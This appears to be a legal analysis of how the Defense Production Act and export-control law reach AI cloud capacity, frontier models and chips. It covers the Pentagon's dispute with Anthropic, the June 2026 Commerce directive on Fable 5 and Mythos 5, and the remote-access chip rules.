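The Defense Production Act can make a cloud company serve the government ahead of its other customers, at the company's usual prices. It can probably also make the company set capacity aside. Its power to force a developer to change a model is doubtful, and it is a poor legal basis for halting a training run on safety grounds. The title of the act that let the government requisition property has lapsed, so the government can use the act to direct a cluster's work but not to take the cluster.

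### Orders, money and information

Title I contains the act's strongest powers. To promote the national defense, the president can use section 101 to put a government contract ahead of a company's other business, make any company he finds capable accept such a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The act's definition of facilities covers most buildings and the services that go with them, so it fits data centers well. The act also defines "national defense" broadly. The definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

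Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly claims priority for its military purchases, including software and IT services. But he cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying that it has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when officials rationed copper and aluminum.

Under Section 101, the president also can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting that market badly enough to cause hardship. The president would need these two findings to ration accelerators nationally, but not to place an order for some of one company's accelerators. The Congressional Research Service describes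 the findings as conditions on Title I in general, but the statute attaches them only to controlling general distribution.

Under Title III, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, buy their products or promise to buy them later, but a company can turn all of this down. In 2025 the Defense Department used the title to justify buying $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, although its text doesn't mention buying shares. The department requested about $30.4 billion for the act in fiscal 2027, more than twice what Congress has appropriated for the act since 2020.

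Under Title VII, section 705 lets the president demand information, and section 707 shields companies from legal claims for obeying orders. Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. President Trump used section 708 in June 2026 to bring weapons manufacturers together over munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

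### An order for a fifth of the accelerators

Suppose a cloud company rents out 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, and all of them are booked. The Defense Department sends it a rated order for 2,000 of them for six months. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department regulations under Title I, governs how the company must respond.

A rated order must state a delivery date and a priority rating. Most are rated DO, which outranks all ordinary commercial orders. A few are rated DX, which outranks DO and is reserved for programs that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has given the highest priority.

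The company must accept the order even though it has no spare machines, because a conflict with unrated business isn't a valid reason to refuse. It normally has 15 working days to reply to a DO order and 10 to a DX order. If it can't deliver by the requested date, perhaps because it needs to build a secure network first, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

To free the 2,000 accelerators, the company can displace any customer without a rating. The rules let it choose how, so it could cut everyone's capacity by a fifth or drop one large customer. It can displace an earlier DO order to fill a DX order, but not to fill a new DO order. The company must also pass the rating on to any supplier it needs to fill the order. At Denton, CoreWeave would place a rated order with Core Scientific if it needed more space in the building.

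The government pays the regular price, and the company may not charge it more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If the company normally charges more for a six-month rental than for a three-year one, it can charge the government the six-month rate. At $3 an hour, the bill comes to $26.3 million. That equals the earlier estimate for requisitioning the same machines, but under a rated order the company keeps the machines and is paid for their use, so it has little to claim compensation for.

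Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the company may refuse in a few cases:

- The buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for something the company doesn't supply.
- The company produces the item or service only for its own use and has sold none of it in the past two years.

The third ground would protect the laboratory in Texas that trains its own model and sells nothing. It wouldn't fully protect SpaceXAI, which trains models in Memphis but also rents capacity to Anthropic. A company that has sold part of its output must accept rated orders up to the amount it has sold.

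A company that willfully refuses a valid order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but its executives would care about the prison term. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

Customers whose orders are displaced bear most of the losses. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put military work for the Vietnam War first. A federal appeals court overturned a judgment of about $24.5 million for the airline, and it was willing to excuse delays caused by informal government requests for priority as well as by written orders.

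Section 707 gives companies immunity from liability but doesn't require the government to reimburse anyone. The Supreme Court said so in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), after the manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, settled with veterans and asked the government to cover the cost. A cloud company that paid a displaced customer to keep the customer's goodwill would therefore be spending its own money. The customer would also have trouble getting compensation from the government because of *Omnia*, the case about the lost steel contract.

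### Reporting training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the act's power to gather information, which is much less intrusive. Besides reporting large clusters, developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected model weights. The reporting threshold for clusters was a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ at the precision commonly used for training, so the threshold was equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. Denton, with the capacity of 253,000, would have exceeded it.

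The legal basis for the reporting duty was reasonable but not certain. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support national defense, and frontier AI plainly matters to the military. But Republican critics called the duty overreach, and a standing system for reporting safety tests looks more like supervision than an industrial survey. Trump revoked the order before a court could rule on it. A later president could probably bring back at least the cluster reports without new legislation, if section 705 were still in force.

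Rozenshtein argues that this history makes it harder for AI companies to claim that the act doesn't apply to AI at all. He argues that it also helps them, because having to report on a model is very different from having to supply one.

### Claude on new terms, or a different Claude

The government threatened to make that jump in February 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer with models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had originally accepted these limits, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he told Anthropic's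 chief executive, Dario Amodei, to agree by that Friday or face the Defense Production Act.

Rozenshtein points out that this threat could mean two things. The government might demand the existing Claude without the contractual limits, or it might demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model itself. The distinction matters because the act doesn't clearly let the government order a product that a company doesn't make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), have claimed this power, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant such a broad power clearly.

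On the first demand, the government would argue that the product stays the same because only the contract terms would change, not the weights or capabilities. Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version of Claude without them. The Commerce Department's rules help Anthropic because they let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. But the department, which answers to the same president as the Pentagon, can direct the supplier to accept the order anyway.

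The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side would win easily. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's broad wording arguably favours the government.

The Defense Production Act's allocation power may not cover what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. To allocate something is to share it out, and a copy of Claude isn't scarce in the way copper was in 1951. Computing time is scarce, but the Pentagon already had access to the model. It wanted permission to use Claude in more ways, and wasn't complaining that Anthropic had served other customers first.

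Retraining is a harder demand to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining Claude counts as developing a "critical technology item", which the act includes in its definition of services. Anthropic would point to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, and the government would have a stronger case under a statute designed to compel production. A court might still hesitate to make a company build something so contrary to its own product, especially under the major questions doctrine.

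Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If deciding how a model responds is an editorial choice, forcing a developer to decide differently may compel it to express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some automated selection of online content as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection goes. It remains unsettled whether the protection covers model training.

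A developer that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Retraining a model takes longer than that, so a court would have time to act, but new contract terms could take effect the same day. Rozenshtein also notes that the threat of an order can be enough if a company would rather give in than test such uncertain law.

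### Blacklisting the supplier

Anthropic didn't give in, and the administration turned to procurement law. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. These measures are hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because a government that needs a company's model badly enough to compel its sale has little reason to call the company a security risk a few days later.

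The ban on doing business with Anthropic would also have affected its access to computing power, because Amazon and SpaceX, which supply it, are both defense contractors. Read literally, the ban would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the government could have cut Anthropic off from its chips without seizing any.

The lawsuits have split because Hegseth used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's supporting record "slim". The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that this didn't cover a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing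 it.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, doesn't mention an adversary. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law in the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on April 8 to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of managing military procurement themselves during the war with Iran (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

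On September 25 the same court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On his reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions was the kind of risk Congress meant, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems closer to the statute's purpose, because almost every supplier limits what its product will do, and the majority's reading could make many of them security risks.

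The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's ruling against the other designation still stands. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

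The majority's reasoning could weaken the government's position if it ever returned to the Defense Production Act. Katsas treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the model's design and operation. If that is right, removing them would change the design, which supports Anthropic's argument that retraining would create a new product. The reasoning helps Anthropic less with the contractual limits, because those do not change the model.

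### Can the act restrict use?

The Defense Production Act's allocation power lets the government restrict how companies use what they already own, though most recent uses of the act have only secured supplies. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a "set-aside" requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders. Under a "directive", the government can tell a company to stop producing something, or forbid it to use certain materials, services or facilities.

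The government has restricted private owners' use of their property in this way before, without buying anything. In October 1950, within two months of the act's passage, it banned new construction of amusement places such as bowling alleys and racetracks to save building materials. In April 2020, FEMA used the allocation power to block exports of masks and medical gloves that it had not approved.

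But both measures also freed something scarce for a use that the government considered more urgent. The Supreme Court treated that connection as essential in *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). Officials had suspended a fuel-oil dealer from the trade for ignoring wartime rationing rules, under a statute with almost the same allocation language as the Defense Production Act. The Court upheld the suspension because a dealer who ignores the rules wastes scarce oil, but it added that officials could not use the allocation power just to punish someone.

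This reasoning would support an order reserving a fifth of every large cluster for military work, provided the president made the findings about scarcity. It might even support a temporary ban on the largest commercial training runs if the military needed the accelerators. Given the gold-mine case, the government might not have to pay the owners for that ban.

An order to leave the chips idle because a model might be dangerous is different, because it frees no computing capacity for anyone else. Government lawyers would point out that "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a dangerous model might attack. That is a serious argument about the act's purpose, but the president still has to pursue that purpose by allocating something. A court would probably require clearer language from Congress before it let the president use a power to ration resources to shut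 down chips for safety reasons.

A president might therefore justify a safety halt by claiming a shortage. Judges tend to defer to the government about what the military needs, so this might work for a while, but the claim would become less convincing the longer the accelerators stood idle.

### The Sable order

In March 2026 the administration used the act to get around state law. Sable Offshore, an oil company, owns platforms off Santa Barbara County in California and the pipeline system that carries their oil. The pipeline burst in 2015, and state requirements were delaying its restart. The Justice Department advised that an order under the act would override those state laws, and the Energy Department ordered Sable to resume operations.

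The argument for this is ordinary conflict preemption, since Sable can't obey both a federal order to operate and a state rule against operating. There is some support in *First Iowa*, where a state permit requirement could not block a federally licensed dam. Section 707 would also protect Sable from state penalties for following the order.

There are good reasons to doubt that the act overrides state permit requirements, though. It has no clause that expressly displaces state environmental or land-use law. Section 707 covers damages and penalties but doesn't mention permits, as Congress might have done if it had meant to excuse companies from needing them. The statute in *First Iowa* gave a federal commission the job of deciding whether and how to build dams, whereas Title I mostly concerns whose order a company fills first. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't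 bind judges.

An order like this is also unusual because the company wants it. Sable had been trying to restart the pipeline, and the order gave it an argument against its regulators. A data center developer held up by New York's pause on permits could ask for the same help. If the Pentagon ordered computing time from the unfinished site, the developer could claim that federal law required it to build.

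That claim would be weaker than Sable's in one important way. The oil under the sea off Santa Barbara can be produced only there, but a data center in Ohio can usually do the same computing as one in New York. If the developer could fill the order from another site, it could obey both governments, and there would be no conflict. The federal government would need to show that it needed capacity at that particular site, perhaps because it was next to a military base or because every other large cluster was full.

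### An act with an expiry date

Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has extended it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30.

The stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September extended the act again, to December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate's draft of that part of the law, replaces the September date in the act with the December one. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs that the signed version extended. Title I is therefore in force until that date, and a president would need another extension to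 run an allocation scheme beyond it.

| Provision | What it does | If Congress misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, section 101 | Rated orders and allocation | Lapses |
| Title III | Loans, purchases and other support | Lapses |
| Section 705 | Demands for information | Lapses |
| Section 707 | Shield for companies that obey orders | Continues |
| Section 708 | Voluntary agreements between companies | Continues |
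| Section 104 | Bars wage and price controls under the act unless Congress approves them | Continues |

A lapse in the Defense Production Act would matter more for compute than for weapons. The act lapsed in 1990 and 1991, but the military kept placing priority orders during the Gulf War under the 1948 plant-seizure statute. That statute probably doesn't cover computing time, so Title I of the act matters most to cloud companies.

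The main proposal for a longer extension, H.R. 7688, would keep the act in force until September 30, 2031, but would limit Title I. The president could use Title I's priority and allocation powers only for a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit any control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The president could extend such a control by up to 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential.

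The requirement of a national emergency is a fairly weak limit because presidents declare emergencies easily and often keep them going for years. It would still have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, since the government would have had to identify an emergency and explain how compelling Anthropic in a contract dispute would help address it. The time limit is firmer, and a rationing scheme for accelerators would have to end within about 18 months. The largest clusters have been growing sixfold in roughly that time.

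The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. In June, members also drafted amendments to the annual defense bill. One published by the House Rules Committee (2026) contained the same limits on Title I, while Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed only the new date. The House passed its defense bill in July, but the Senate's version had not reached the floor by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Another short extension would leave the president's Title I powers as broad as they are now.

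## Can export-control law be used to switch off a model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop a company from offering a finished model, which the Defense Production Act is badly suited to do. It told Anthropic that no foreigner could use its two newest models without a license, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days and ended after negotiations, without a court ruling on whether they were lawful. They were probably unlawful, at least for ordinary users who only typed questions into a website, but export-control law gives the government much stronger authority over chips.

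### Exports that stay in the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date. It defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including over the internet. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a chip designer in California shows controlled blueprints to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the company as having sent the blueprints to India. U.S. citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

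The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most items can leave the country without a license. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The bureau normally publishes its license requirements, but it can also notify a single company by letter that certain exports now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule. Nvidia received one about its best AI chips in August 2022, and the public rule followed in October. The letters take effect immediately and the government doesn't publish them,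 so a company's competitors may not know about them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. A reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards prompted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to send the company a letter on June 12. The letter said Anthropic would need a license before it exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

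The order barred foreigners but not Americans, so it covered a bank in London, a student in Texas on a visa, and Anthropic's foreign employees in California. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, because people can open an account with little more than an email address. The company concluded it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and within hours it had disabled both models worldwide, while its other models stayed online.

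In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process. David Sacks, formerly the White House's top adviser on AI, defended the order as a reluctant last resort. He said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

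Commerce then relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 named American institutions, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the June 26 letter did not mention Fable 5, the version ordinary customers had been using. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with stricter filters on cybersecurity requests and said it would give the government access to future models before their release. It was not clear which changes or promises had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

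All this happened within a month of an executive order that was supposed to make such cooperation voluntary. On June 2 President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a system for developers to give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which "trusted partners" would get it early. Security officials had 60 days to devise a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the system should cover, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The firm argues that private directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary system coercive in practice.

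Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, came close to confirming this at a hearing in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without any public order. Such agreements may be the more lasting effect of the June directive, because a developer that agrees to hold back a model has nothing to challenge in court.

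### What crosses the border?

When someone in Toronto uses a hosted model, they send text to the developer's servers and get text back, but the weights stay on the servers. The government therefore had to explain what Anthropic was exporting.

Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights are the easiest case. Sending a copy abroad would be an export, and letting a foreign employee work with the file would probably be a deemed export if the weights were controlled technology. But a rule about weights wouldn't affect customers, who never receive them. It would mainly have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working with them, perhaps including the people best able to repair the safeguards.

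Lutnick's letter went further and treated access to the running model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count. Users of Fable 5 received neither source code nor object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules on deemed exports don't cover object code anyway, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

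The bureau has also advised, in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found the opinions still posted on the bureau's website in June 2026. The bureau lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items. A court would ask why the bureau wanted a power that it later claimed to have already, though a pending bill doesn't prove what existing law means, since its sponsors may only want to remove doubt.

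The government's best answer is distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. If a competitor can copy much of a model's ability this way, access transfers something valuable even if the weights are never transferred. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it is harder to fit into the current rules, because the same could be said of object code.

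Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis, which is to treat the model's individual answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that told a foreign user how to build one could therefore be an export of technology. That argument seems sound for dangerous answers, but it doesn't explain why foreign users needed a license for harmless ones, such as help with a spreadsheet. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two kinds of request. Lutnick did not argue this in his letter, and the two sides disagreed about how well the filters worked.

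Anthropic could also have argued that its models fell under the regulations' exemption for published software. That argument would probably have failed, because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain or pass on a copy.

Commerce might have had a simpler case under an existing rule on weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule but didn't formally rescind it until November 2026, so the control on weights was still in the regulations in June. Using it would have meant reviving a policy the administration had attacked, and it wouldn't have affected most customers' access.

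### An emergency power that skipped a step

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The text helps the government by giving, as an example of an interim control, informing a person that a license is required. It also doesn't require a specific finding about a foreign customer. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

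However, the power covers only technologies the government has already identified through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters didn't need the kind of review that license applications get. He described the usual practice correctly, but the usual letter rests on a different part of the regulations, and practice can't remove a step that the statute requires for emerging technologies.

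The government would reply that a months-long process defeats the purpose of an interim control. If officials find that a model could help foreign hackers within days of its release, inviting comments is not much use. That is a good reason for Congress to write a time-limited emergency exception, but a weaker reason for a court to read one into the act, particularly under the major questions doctrine.

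The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will obtain an item. The government had a respectable factual case on this ground. Mayer Brown, though skeptical of the order overall, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some basis for seeing such a risk. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment, and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.

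Even so, the letter went much further than the risk required. The section is about a handful of countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government could argue that a ban limited to China would achieve little because a Chinese agent can easily open an account in Canada. But any widely sold product can be passed on through another country, so accepting that argument would leave the words "specific exports" with almost no meaning.

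Critics also thought the government had singled Anthropic out, because it was fighting the company in court over the Pentagon blacklist and reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. An exporter usually can't defeat a license requirement by showing that a competitor doesn't face one. It would have a stronger case with evidence that officials were punishing it for its views, as Judge Lin's ruling in the blacklist case showed two months later.

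### Little review and no taking

Anthropic had few quick ways to fight the order. It could apply for a license or appeal within the bureau, but the officials who had just restricted it would have made the decision. Going to court would have been harder than in most disputes with a federal agency, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that people normally use to challenge agencies. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. Ignoring the letter to test its legality would have risked prosecution, with prison terms of up to 20 years for willful violations.

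Anthropic negotiated, and its engineers met officials almost every day. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also relied on the protection for "informational materials" in IEEPA, the emergency powers act. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so Legion no longer needed most of what it had asked the court to do.

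Nobody had a strong claim for compensation. The government didn't take possession of the models, use them or obtain the weights through the order. Anthropic kept the weights and could still use its rented computing capacity for other models, and the letter didn't stop it from serving Americans. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. An 18-day interruption to two products would also be very unlikely to count as a regulatory taking.

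Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That right might help Legion show that the order harmed it, but *Omnia*, the case about the lost steel, suggests that the government didn't have to pay for frustrating the contract. An export order can cut off a developer's revenue from a product within hours, is difficult to challenge in court, and almost never comes with compensation.

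### Chips and the data centers that rent them out

When Nvidia ships accelerators overseas, there is no dispute that it is exporting them. The government has required licenses for advanced chips going to China since 2022, and The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which shipments now need one. In May 2026, the bureau reminded exporters that a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in another country.

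The rules on China have loosened somewhat for older chips. Since January 15, 2026, the bureau has considered applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Previously, it expected to refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, testing by an independent American laboratory, and checks on who will use the chips, including remote users.

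The government also wants 25% of the proceeds. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee in connection with a license application, so Lawfare argues that the charge is illegal. The government routes the chips from Taiwan to China through the United States, and may argue that the charge is therefore not a license fee. Nvidia is unlikely to sue because it wants the sales, but an American customer whose own order took longer or cost more because of Chinese demand might be able to.

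Controls on shipments don't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia. For years the bureau's position was that renting out computing power isn't an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. In November 2026 it issued a rule to close that gap, effective November 19. Exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or some 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the capacity at Denton.

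The rule puts most of the work on the seller. Nvidia, for example, has to find out whether the operator of a foreign data center checks its customers and who owns them. If the operator can't or won't say, the bureau presumes that the seller knows about the Chinese customer. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the seller files monthly reports.

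This approach is legally sounder than the June directive because it mostly regulates physical exports. When a chip crosses a border, the government sets conditions on where it may go and how it may be used there. The bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. Chips that are already abroad are the difficult part. If a data center in Thailand starts renting to a Chinese customer, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within Thailand, although nobody has moved them. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until about February 17 to get a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition they would break without one. WilmerHale also doubts whether the act authorizes every part of the rule. The bureau's announcement said, unusually,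 that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to do so.

These disputes may matter to American owners even if they never sell anything abroad. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in Denton, Texas, uses chips that have never left the United States, so the November rule doesn't appear to apply. Americans need a license to knowingly support military intelligence work for China, and the bureau warned in May 2025 that renting out chips to train a model for such work could break that rule. Ordinary commercial rental seems to remain legal. This is odd, because American officials could monitor a customer in Texas much more closely than one in Malaysia. If Commerce's June theory is correct and remote use is an export, the department could presumably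 require a license for the Texas rental too.

### Who is the customer?

Most of these rules depend on knowing who is using the machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The proposal relied mainly on IEEPA and on an order Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. The AI reporting duty came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. No final rule appears to have followed. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a much milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

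If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities from identity checks in June, it could have obeyed the directive and kept serving Americans, and the directive would have done far less damage. But identity checks also give officials less reason to hesitate before issuing such an order, because they can cut off foreigners without angering millions of American users.

At the start of December 2026, the main measures stood as follows:

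| Measure | What it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for advanced chips | Exports to about 45 countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere | In force |
| Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Sales to China and Macau | In force since January 15 |
| Remote-access rule | Chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese and certain other companies | In force since November 19; comments open until January 19 |
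| Control on model weights | Exports of unpublished weights above 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced; rescinded in November |
| June 12 directive | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on June 30 |
| Executive order of June 2 | Early government access to frontier models | Voluntary |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items | Passed by the House, not the Senate |
| Identity checks by US cloud companies | Foreign customers | Proposed in 2024; apparently never adopted |

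The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January. Commerce would still rely on a 2018 statute that doesn't mention remote access, and the next developer to receive a letter like Anthropic's could make the same arguments.

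## What would a lawful limit on training runs, or a public stake, require?

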